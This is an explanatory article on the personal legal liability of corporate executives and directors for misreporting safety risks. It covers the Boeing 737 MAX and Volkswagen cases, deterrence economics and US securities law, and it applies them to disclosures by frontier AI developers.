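# Personal liability of directors and executives for misreporting safety risks, and its application to AI developers

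## What safety misreporting is and who can answer for it

Companies that build dangerous technology usually know more about its dangers than anyone outside, and investors, regulators and customers depend on what those companies tell them. Safety misreporting means giving any of these groups, or the public, false or misleading information about a technology's dangers, or withholding information about them. The company is normally held liable. Under personal liability, an individual who did, approved or failed to prevent the misreporting can also face damages, fines, loss of pay, a ban from office or prison.

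Personal liability for misreporting safety risks comes from securities law, criminal law, company law and the safety statutes of particular industries. Prosecutors, agencies and shareholders have used these laws with mixed results in aviation, nuclear power, medicine, car-making and finance. The question of personal liability now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because they publish assurances about systems that few outsiders can test.

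A company is a legal person that can own property, pay a fine and stand trial in its own name, but it acts only through people. Shareholders own it and elect its directors, who oversee the business as a board. The board appoints the officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, who run the company from day to day. The chief executive usually sits on the board too. Regulators are the public bodies that license the product or police what the company discloses. Employees well below the rank of officer can also misreport, and in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the misreporting to the regulator began with them.

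### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner it had sold since the 1960s. Larger engines changed the aerodynamics so that the nose pitched up in sharp, high-speed turns, which matter for certification but which airline pilots would not expect to fly. Boeing's engineers corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilot. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow, so one faulty sensor was enough to activate it.

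Boeing staff's statements to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are unusually well documented because the company admitted the facts in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), a settlement in which prosecutors file a charge but postpone pursuing it while the company meets conditions. Two FAA groups had to approve the aircraft. One judged whether it was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much retraining pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish in hours on a tablet, rather than "Level D", which meant sessions in a full-flight simulator. Using Boeing's own estimate of the cost of simulator training, prosecutors calculated that avoiding it saved the company $243.6 million.

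In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS could act only in a high-speed turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. That matched the design at the time. Boeing then extended the range down to Mach 0.2, which included the speeds around takeoff and landing. Its staff told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally settled on Level B in August 2016.

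That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot found while flying a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, since no one had told them. Neither man corrected the FAA. Days later the chief pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, and in January 2017 he repeated the request, saying the system worked "way outside the normal operating envelope". The FAA published its report in July 2017 with Level B training and no mention of MCAS, and the manuals that US airlines gave their pilots didn't mention it either.

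On October 29, 2018, false sensor readings triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard. Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), a law firm's account of later findings by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reports that an internal Safety Review Board concluded in November that unintended activation of MCAS was an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, learned of that conclusion in mid-November. By November 20 the share price had fallen more than 11%. Muilenburg complained by email that the company was playing too much defense, and suggested removing mention of the planned software redesign from a draft press release.

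Boeing issued the release on November 27. It cited an Indonesian government report for facts that pointed toward pilot error and poor maintenance, did not mention MCAS, and assured customers and passengers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing's shares rose 4.8%. On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people, and three days later US authorities grounded the fleet. In April Muilenburg told analysts that there had been no "surprise or gap" in certification. By then Boeing's lawyers had told him of the pilots' chat, and an internal review had found gaps in the certification paperwork.

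### Four forms of misreporting

The plainest form of misreporting is a false statement. The January 2017 email is an example, because Boeing has admitted that the pilot knew by then that MCAS operated at ordinary flying speeds. The same description had been accurate in 2015. Whether a technical statement is false can depend on when it was made, because engineers change designs.

A half-truth uses accurate facts, selected so that the whole misleads. Boeing's November 2018 press release fits that description. The Indonesian report contained the facts it cited about pilots and maintenance, but a reader who saw only those facts and a general assurance of safety would not have guessed that Boeing had found a defect and was redesigning the software.

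Failure to report is silence where someone had a duty to speak. Shortly after the simulator flight, an FAA official asked the chief technical pilot about it, and he did not disclose the wider speed range. In most settings, silence alone breaks no law. The duty to speak must come from a statute, a license condition, a regulator's known reliance on the company, or an earlier statement that has since become misleading. In an industry without mandatory reporting, an executive who stays quiet about a danger may have done nothing unlawful.

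Misreporting is harder to establish when an executive suspects bad news and arranges not to receive it. US courts call this willful blindness and treat it as equivalent to knowledge, but the Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The person must believe that a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Boeing's shareholders made a related complaint when they accused the directors of a "complete failure to establish a reporting system for airplane safety". A board that never asks about safety is less blameworthy than one that deliberately avoids hearing about it, but in both cases the company's leaders can truthfully say that they did not know.

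### Four audiences, protected by different law

Securities law protects *investors* by forbidding misleading statements about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would have found important. It applies most strongly to issuers, which are companies whose securities are offered or traded and which must report under that law. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November, so both must now make regular disclosures to the market.

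Knowingly lying to a federal *regulator* about a material matter is a crime, whether or not anyone loses money. Conspiring to defraud the United States is also a crime, and it includes conspiring to obstruct an agency's lawful work by dishonest means. Prosecutors charged Boeing with this offense. Industry-specific statutes also require reports of particular defects or accidents.

*Customers* rely on contract, consumer-protection and ordinary fraud law. Boeing's direct customers were airlines, and its 2021 agreement with prosecutors provided $1.77 billion for their losses from the grounding.

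*The public* has the least protection against misleading statements about safety. People injured by a product can sue over the product, but US law has no general offense of misleading the public about a danger. Boeing addressed its November 2018 assurance to airlines and their passengers, but the SEC could act on it because investors also read it. Under the SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2024), the $201 million in penalties over Boeing's public statements goes to a fund for investors who lost money. The families of those killed had other sources of compensation, including $500 million under Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department, but none of that money was a remedy for the November 2018 press release.

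### Fault and proof

A claim against a company or an executive can take three legal routes. In a *civil* case, a private party or an agency asks a court for money or an order, and generally must show that its version is more likely true than not. In an *administrative* case, an agency issues the order itself, usually on the same standard of proof. The SEC took this route with Muilenburg in 2022. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that a person has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks penalties for fraud, so an executive can now insist that such a case be heard in court. Only the government can bring a *criminal* case, which can end in prison, and it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

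The state of mind that the accuser must prove also varies. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so an honest executive who should have checked can be negligent. Recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care in the face of a danger that the person saw or that was too obvious to miss. Knowledge means that the speaker was aware that the statement was false. Securities lawyers group knowledge and recklessness as scienter, the state of mind that fraud requires. Criminal fraud normally also requires an intent to deceive. By contrast, a few safety statutes allow a court to convict a senior manager who had the power to prevent a violation, even without proof that the manager knew of it.

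A regulator can charge a lower level of fault than it alleges. The SEC (2022) asserted when it announced its case that Boeing and Muilenburg "knew" that MCAS posed an ongoing safety issue when they gave their assurance. Yet it charged them only with negligence, under two provisions of the Securities Act that do not require scienter. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the claim about what Muilenburg knew.

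### Who faced which mechanism

Four mechanisms came into play over the 737 MAX, each with its own target.

| Who faced it | Mechanism | Who brought it | Fault alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States | Justice Department | Intent to defraud |
| Mark Forkner, former chief technical pilot | Criminal trial for fraud | Justice Department | Intent to defraud |
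| Boeing and Dennis Muilenburg | Administrative orders under the Securities Act | SEC | Negligence |
| Boeing's directors | Derivative suit (a claim that shareholders bring on the company's behalf) over their duty to oversee safety | Shareholders | Conscious breach of duty |

Boeing's admissions about its pilots bind only Boeing. Forkner had not agreed to them, so prosecutors still had to prove their case against him.

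WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) traces the history of the charge against the company. Prosecutors filed it in January 2021 and deferred it under an agreement with Boeing. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the two sides reached a new deal, under which Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge that November. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused the families' request to revive the case, and in May it declined to rehear the matter, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Boeing has no conviction for the offense, although it accepted in 2021 that the facts established it beyond a reasonable doubt.

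No senior executive faced a criminal charge. In the 2021 agreement, the US Department of Justice said that senior management had not facilitated the deception of the FAA. On the government's account, technical pilots hid the wider speed range from the training group in 2016, while the chief executive made his misleading statements two years later and to a different audience. Large companies routinely divide knowledge and authority in this way, which makes personal liability difficult to establish because the employee who knows the technical fact is often not the one who signs the public assurance.

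### What a safety claim can be checked against

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that an AI executive can be held personally accountable for misstating revenue but risks nothing by making dangerous decisions about a product. Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is arguing for a burden on companies he partly owns. He overstates the legal difference, since Muilenburg paid $1 million over statements about safety. But claims about revenue and claims about safety do differ in how an outsider can check them.

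Under US accounting standards, a company generally records a sale when the customer gains control of the goods or service, so an auditor can check a revenue figure against the contract and the delivery record. If the figure is wrong, the company may have to issue a restatement, a formal correction of accounts it has already published. Some of Boeing's safety claims were almost as easy to check. For example, whether MCAS could act below Mach 0.6 was a factual question, and Boeing's engineers knew the answer.

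There was no such answer for the assurance that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." The SEC argued that nobody could honestly give that assurance while leaving out the Safety Review Board's finding. It did not try to show that the aircraft was less safe than others. A detailed rulebook would not have settled the matter either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure observed that Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with FAA regulations. The committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

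"This model is safe to release" is a similarly loose claim, and no generally accepted standard specifies which tests an AI model must pass before release, or how often it may behave dangerously and still count as safe. The nearest substitute is the developer's own safety framework, its published rules for testing models and for responding when one reaches a danger threshold, but the developer can rewrite those rules. It would be easier to hold an executive to account for a narrower statement, such as that the company ran a particular test before release, that the result fell below a stated threshold, or that its own safety staff had raised no objection.

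## Why the law punishes executives as well as companies

An executive who misstates a safety risk usually expects to gain from it, such as by earning a bonus, raising the share price or keeping a job they would have lost by reporting the risk accurately. Economists ask how severe a punishment must be to deter an executive who weighs that gain against the risk of being punished. The answer depends on how likely punishment is, and the chance can be very small for any one person when a large company misreports.

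### The deterrence model

Suppose that an executive gains *b* by misreporting and loses *F* if punishment follows, which happens with probability *p*. The expected cost of misreporting is *p* times *F*, so an executive who cares only about money will refrain if

*pF* > *b*

Under the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, punishment deters an executive from misreporting if the loss it would bring, multiplied by the chance of being punished, exceeds the gain. If an executive would gain $10 million and has a one in three chance of being punished, the loss must be more than $30 million. That figure includes every loss that comes with punishment, such as fines, dismissal and repayment of the gain itself.

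The probability *p* is the chance that someone detects the misreporting, investigators attribute it to a particular person, and they then prove the case against that person. If, for illustration, the chance of detection is 0.3, the chance of attribution after detection is 0.5, and the chance of proof after attribution is 0.2, then *p* is only 0.03 and *F* must exceed $333 million. A low chance at any one step weakens the whole threat. After the two 737 MAX crashes, for example, the deception of the FAA had been detected, but prosecutors still did not attribute it to anyone in senior management.

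Few people have $333 million, and a fine larger than a person's wealth deters no more than a fine equal to it. This is the economic argument for prison, which can still deter someone who has no money left to lose, and for bans from office, which take away future earnings.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) give several reasons not to rely too heavily on prison. It is expensive, and a long sentence for a fairly minor offense can seem unjust even if the authorities rarely catch offenders. The threat of a very severe penalty can also pressure an innocent person into pleading guilty. They cite research suggesting that people respond more to a probable, modest penalty than to an improbable, severe one. If that research is right, better detection and proof will deter more than the formula implies, because the formula treats the two penalties as equivalent.

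### When a fine on the company falls short

In principle, fining the company could make it unnecessary to punish executives, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has good reason to reward careful employees and penalize careless ones. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) uses a numerical example to show how this can fail.

In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 but reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile. The company pays for any accident, but the most it can do to the employee is withhold a year's pay, about $32,300. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, an expected loss of about $970. This is less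 than half the cost of taking care, so the employee doesn't take care.

Now suppose the state adds a $100,000 fine, which the company could not have collected itself. The employee would demand slightly higher pay for running this risk, and with that pay included, an accident now costs the employee about $133,000. Three percent of that is about $4,000, which is more than the cost of care. The company gains too, because its total cost per employee, including wages and liability, falls from $50,000 to $37,000, as long as the court subtracts the employee's fine from what the company owes.

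The company's own discipline is therefore too weak whenever the harm is much larger than what the company can take from the person responsible. Polinsky and Shavell pointed to the Bhopal chemical disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which no employee had nearly enough assets to cover the damage. They also doubted that most chief executives were worth several million dollars. That now looks dated for large companies, but even a rich executive's wealth is still far less than the billions a disaster can cost.

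One proposal would hold the company liable for harm regardless of fault, but penalize an employee only for falling below a required standard of care. Employees who meet the standard escape punishment altogether, so the state can threaten prison without often having to use it. But if courts sometimes mistakenly punish people who did meet the standard, employees will take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. That danger is greater where nobody agrees on the standard, as with the release of an AI model.

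A fine also can't take more from a company than the company is worth. If a company worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of damage, its owners can lose only $50 billion, so the risk of any further damage gives them no additional financial reason to be careful. The company's value doesn't limit an executive's prison sentence.

Another difficulty is that a hidden danger can take years to cause harm. Arlen and Kraakman point out that by the time anyone detects a manager's misconduct, the manager may have retired or moved to another company. They also draw on Jennifer Arlen and William Carney's 1992 article on companies' liability for fraud by their staff, *Vicarious Liability for Fraud on Securities Markets*. A manager who expects to lose the job if the truth comes out has little to fear from being fired for lying. Higher pay won't help either, because the manager would lose that too by being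 honest. A personal fine or prison sentence can still deter such a manager, who can avoid it by telling the truth.

Finally, the people who decide to misreport rarely pay the company's fine. Shareholders pay it, and in a securities fraud they may be the same investors the company misled. They often lose a great deal even without a fine. According to a University of Washington summary of research led by the finance professor Jonathan Karpoff, 585 companies that US authorities disciplined for financial misrepresentation lost an average of 41% of their market value after the news spread. Legal penalties were a small part of the loss, and most of it came from lost customers and higher financing costs. A somewhat larger fine would probably add little to that pressure on shareholders, and executives feel the pressure mainly through their own shares.

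### Whether companies will discipline their own staff

The main reply to these arguments is that a company facing a heavy enough penalty will police its own people, often better than the state would. Arlen and Kraakman emphasize this advantage. A company can usually identify the culprit more cheaply than a prosecutor. It can also base pay on long-run rather than short-run profit, have outside lawyers review its disclosure documents, and monitor its staff continuously.

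A company that investigates its staff may uncover evidence that makes it liable. Arlen and Kraakman call this a "perverse effect" of holding companies automatically responsible for everything their staff do, and in some cases a company avoids investigating at all. An AI developer may be reluctant to run a safety test for similar reasons. Arlen and Kraakman propose starting with a high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report wrongdoing. A company that did everything required would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, which is $300 million for harm of $100 million and a one-in-three chance of detection.

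Dividing the harm by the probability that the company is held liable corrects for the cases in which it escapes. Polinsky and Shavell accept that correction but argue that any further increase is wasteful. A company that already expects to pay for the full harm is doing what it can to control its staff. A larger fine wouldn't give it more power over them and would mostly raise the price of its product. They note, however, that a larger fine might persuade a company to pay unusually high wages so that employees have more to lose.

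Companies are least dependable at disciplining their own top executives. Arlen and Kraakman assume that a company's enforcement policy serves its shareholders, but acknowledge that managers of listed companies don't always serve them. They suggest that an additional penalty or reward for individual managers may remedy this. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it may depend on that person for its information about safety.

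### Detection and its consequences

The chance that a fraud will be detected is hard to measure because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this chance using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. After the scandal at its client Enron, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had strong reasons to examine those companies closely.

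The researchers compared how often frauds that began before the end of November 2001 came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups, which earlier research on audit quality supports, and attributed any difference to the extra scrutiny. If frauds were exposed three times as often at former Andersen clients, for example, a fraud at another company had at most a one-in-three chance of detection.

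That is close to their best estimate of 0.33, which had a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Different measures of misconduct gave results from 0.29 to 0.52. The true figure could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds. They calculated that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the cases settled without a court deciding whether anyone intended to deceive.

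The estimate may not apply to safety misreporting. Accidents publicly expose some false safety claims, as they did at Boeing. But before an accident, companies often have no independent auditor whose job is to check what their engineers know.

People whom the authorities do identify usually suffer for it. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department named as responsible in 788 enforcement actions from January 1978 to September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Of the whole group, 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, including jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs where the misconduct had cost shareholders more and where the company was better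 governed, which gives some support to the idea that companies discipline their own staff. The study covers only people who were caught, so it helps to estimate *F* for them but is of little use for estimating *p*.

Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2020), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, estimated the gains and losses of top managers in serious cases from a later period, 2003 to 2016. They estimated that 32.9% of the managers made a net gain even though the misconduct was discovered. Their sample combined 37 SEC enforcement actions, 100 shareholder class actions and the 100 restatements that investors had punished most heavily. The share of managers with a net gain was 8.1% in the SEC cases and 43.5% in the restatements, where there was often no formal accusation of fraud.

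In a 2018 draft, Amiram and colleagues put the average gain at $10 million and the average loss at $26.7 million, mostly from falling share values and lost earnings. With those averages in the formula, misreporting is profitable on average unless *p* is above about 37%. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate for detection alone is slightly lower, and allowing for attribution and proof would reduce *p* further. The comparison is rough because the draft left out non-financial harms such as disgrace. It also excluded people in the SEC cases who were under criminal investigation, who stood to lose the most.

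The same draft found that companies fired only 39% of the managers when the misconduct came out, compared with the 93% who lost their jobs in the earlier study. At least part of the difference is because many of the later cases never led to an enforcement action. Of those fired, 64% found new work, usually at small private companies, where a ban on running a listed company would not apply.

### Indemnification and insurance

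A financial penalty deters executives only to the extent that they expect to pay it themselves. The company may indemnify them, which means it pays their legal costs, settlements or judgments. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which the company normally buys, pays claims made against them personally. If an insurer covers $29 million of a $30 million settlement, the executive pays only $1 million, so misreporting that earned him or her $10 million is still profitable.

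Both arrangements for protecting executives are defensible. Executives make risky decisions and courts make mistakes, so without protection capable people might refuse the job or manage too cautiously. Polinsky and Shavell would allow both arrangements, provided that the employee's liability and the company's together equal the harm. Whoever arranges the protection would then have to weigh its benefits against the cost of greater carelessness. Their argument concerns accidents, though, and is harder to apply to an executive who lies.

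Neither indemnification by the company nor directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can spare an executive a prison sentence or a ban from office. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, also limits indemnification to people who acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, where any damages go to the company, Delaware generally allows the company to reimburse only legal expenses, although D&O insurance can cover the rest.

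The insurance does not protect executives whom a court has convicted, and Dyck and colleagues give this as the reason that the alleged frauds in their data all settled before a final verdict. A finding of fraud at trial could leave the executive without cover and the investors without an insurer to collect from, so both sides have reason to settle. Insurance can therefore reduce the chance that fraud is proved, as well as the executive's personal loss.

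Outside directors, who sit on the board but don't work for the company, almost never pay from their own pockets. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had done so. Most involved circumstances that should not recur at a company with up-to-date directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. Even insured directors face some risk if a securities claim is unusually strong and the directors most at fault are wealthy. Otherwise, a lawsuit mainly takes up their time, causes them aggravation and may damage their reputation.

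In a separate policy paper, Black and colleagues argued that it is justifiable for directors to pay so rarely with their own money, and observed that market and political forces have tended to restore this situation whenever something threatened it. Their count excludes chief executives and other officers, who know more about the business and more often make its public statements.

### The Volkswagen settlement

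Volkswagen's settlement with its former executives shows how small a chief executive's share of the cost can be, even when he pays. The company had fitted diesel cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests. The scandal cost it more than €30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). In 2021 Volkswagen settled its claims against Martin Winterkorn, its former chief executive, and Rupert Stadler, the former head of its Audi subsidiary. These claims were separate from the criminal cases against them.

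The law firm ADVANT Beiten's *D&O and Dieselgate* puts the package at around €288 million. The D&O insurers owed €270 million of that, or about 94%. Former chief executive Winterkorn owed €11.2 million, about 4%, and Stadler owed €4.1 million. The package was less than 1% of what the scandal had cost Volkswagen.

Shareholders approved the package in July 2021, but some of them challenged the vote. On September 30, 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice annulled the approval of the insurers' part and sent the dispute over the approval of the two executives' settlements back to the appeal court (BGH, 2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Volkswagen had failed to tell shareholders before the vote that the deal also freed most other executives from liability. According to Bloomberg Law, the court's concern about Winterkorn and Stadler was that Volkswagen had not allowed shareholders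 to ask about the two men's assets. Without that information, shareholders could not judge how heavy a loss €11.2 million was for Winterkorn.

Volkswagen's shareholders have since approved a new settlement with the insurers and confirmed the one with Winterkorn. The SdK, a German investors' association, has sued to overturn both votes.

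## Liability for misleading investors about safety

Investors and the SEC can sue an executive personally over a misleading statement about safety if the statement bears on the value of a security. Most of these claims use Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule covers fraud in connection with any purchase or sale of securities, so it applies to both listed companies and private companies that raise money from investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter but covers only the registration statement, the disclosure document a company files before selling shares to the public.

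### What an investor must prove under Rule 10b-5

Part (b) of Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact, and omissions of material fact that make a statement misleading. Parts (a) and (c) forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. An investor who sues over a statement must prove that it was false or misleading about a material fact, that the defendant acted with scienter, that the investor relied on the statement in buying or selling securities, and that the statement caused the investor a financial loss.

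Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors must identify the *false or misleading statement* in their complaint and explain why it was false at the time, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. They therefore depend on leaks, accidents and regulators' findings. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that a federal court in Michigan compared this public account with what Cruise had to tell regulators. The court found the gaps between them enough to allege both falsity and scienter, and let key claims proceed in March 2025.

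A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. The Supreme Court applied that test to a safety problem in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that made up about 70% of its sales. According to the investors' complaint, a doctor told the company in 1999 that some users had lost their sense of smell, and by September 2003 another doctor had seen ten such patients. Matrixx warned him not to use the product's name in a conference presentation. In October it told investors that Zicam was "poised for growth". Early in 2004 it called reports linking Zicam to loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading", as the law firm Morgan Lewis recounts in *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

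The Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that adverse reports cannot be material if there are too few of them to be statistically significant. It told judges to consider the source, content and context of the reports, and accepted that many would still be immaterial. By the same reasoning, a few credible test results showing dangerous behavior in an AI developer's main product could be material, even if the developer had run too few tests to estimate how often the behavior occurs.

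*Scienter* is harder to prove. The complaint must support a "strong inference" of it, which the Supreme Court has defined as one at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The Court has not decided whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts accept it. Investors suing a chief executive over a defect that engineers knew about need evidence that the executive was told about it, such as an email or briefing, or that the danger was too obvious to miss.

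*Reliance* is easier to prove for investors in listed companies. Courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements, so anyone who bought at that price relied on them indirectly. This presumption does not extend to investors in private companies, and defendants can rebut it by showing that the statement did not affect the price. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a statement's generic wording can be evidence that it had no such effect. A class action based on "Safety is our priority" is therefore weaker than one based on a specific test result.

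Finally, investors must show that the misstatement caused their loss. The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying too much for the shares is not enough by itself. The price must fall because the truth emerges. Matrixx shares, for example, dropped from $13.55 to $11.97 after a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration was looking into complaints about Zicam. If the danger stays hidden, or the share price doesn't fall when the danger is revealed, investors have no loss to recover.

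The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. It also does not have to prove scienter if it charges negligence under Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, as it did with Boeing and Muilenburg.

### Whose statement it is

Engineers, lawyers and press officers may all work on a company's safety statement before an executive approves it. Under *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the "maker" of a statement is the person or entity with ultimate authority over what it says and whether to issue it. The Supreme Court compared a drafter to a speechwriter. If an engineer writes a misleading passage for the chief executive's speech, the maker of the statement is the chief executive who delivers it, not the engineer.

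People who spread a false statement can be liable even if they did not make it. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), an investment banker emailed prospective investors a description of a client's assets that he knew was false. His boss had supplied the content, so the banker was not legally its maker. The Supreme Court held that he had violated the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, because he sent the emails intending to defraud. The SEC, unlike private investors, can also sue people who knowingly or recklessly help someone else commit fraud.

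Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act makes a person who controls a violator liable for the same damages, unless the controlling person shows that he or she acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. A chief executive can therefore be liable without having made the misleading statement, but holding the title is not always enough. Courts disagree over how much actual control investors must show, and some also require evidence that the executive took a culpable part in the fraud.

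### Registration statements

A company and the people who sign its registration statement face heavier liability when it first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11, buyers can sue over a material misstatement or omission in that document without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. They can sue every director, everyone who signed and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). The signatories must include the chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the board. Buyers normally don't need to prove that they relied on the misstatement or omission, and the defendants have to prove that something else caused the loss. But buyers must trace their shares to that registration statement, which can be difficult once older shares are trading alongside the new ones.

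The company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful, but individuals can, through what is known as the due diligence defense. They must show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the document was accurate. For parts that a named expert has certified, such as audited accounts, they generally need only show that they had no reason to doubt the expert.

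In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected the defense of an outside director who had joined shortly before the offering and relied on management's assurances. A director of an AI developer who approved a passage on safety testing without asking to see any results would have similar difficulty establishing a defense. The standard for a reasonable investigation is less settled for a model's safety than for a set of accounts.

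The 1995 Act protects companies from private claims over a forward-looking statement if the statement carries meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so it would not cover a prediction about future safeguards in the registration statement for a company's first listing, such as Anthropic's. Courts may still find that specific warnings elsewhere in the document kept the prediction from misleading anyone.

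### Praise, opinions, silence and warnings

Courts often dismiss investors' claims over safety statements because the statements were too vague. They call general praise "puffery" and assume that reasonable investors ignore it. A technical term can turn praise into a statement that someone can check. In the Cruise case, executives had described the cars both as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4" autonomy. The court held that investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. But "Level 4" has a published engineering definition, so investors could sue over that term. This gives companies a reason to be vague, and Pao and colleagues, who are partners at a law firm, therefore advise them to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public.

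The Supreme Court set out a separate rule for opinions in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false supporting fact, or if it misleads investors about the basis for it.

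If a company says "we believe our conduct is lawful," investors would expect it to have made a meaningful legal inquiry. The statement could mislead them if the company had not consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. But the company need not disclose every doubt. In the Court's example, six senior attorneys approve a practice and one junior attorney objects. Leaving out the objection does not make the opinion misleading, even if the junior attorney turns out to be right.

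*Omnicare* concerned Section 11, but appeals courts have also applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. That reasoning bears directly on a statement such as "we believe this model is safe to release". Investors would have a plausible claim if the developer had skipped the tests that such a statement implies, or had overruled its safety team without saying so. A single researcher's dissent would support only a weak claim. Investors' complaint would also need to identify the facts the developer omitted, which the Court conceded is "no small task for an investor."

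A company can often avoid liability for misleading investors about a risk by saying nothing about it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors complained that a company storing high-sulfur fuel oil had never discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel. The company's shares fell 41% when it announced a drop in storage contracts. SEC rules require companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results. The Supreme Court unanimously held that breaking this requirement does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers half-truths but not "pure omissions". Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules, and Section 11 covers the omission of facts that the law required a registration statement to include.

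Companies' filings list risks that could hurt the business, but a warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, applied this principle to Google's parent company in *In re Alphabet* (2021). Alphabet had discovered a software flaw that exposed users' private data, yet it told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Facebook* (2023), the same court revived claims that Facebook had described the misuse of user data as a possibility when it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused the data. The court reasoned that such a statement could mislead even if the damage to Facebook's business was still unknown. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook ruling but dismissed the appeal in November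 2024 without deciding it.

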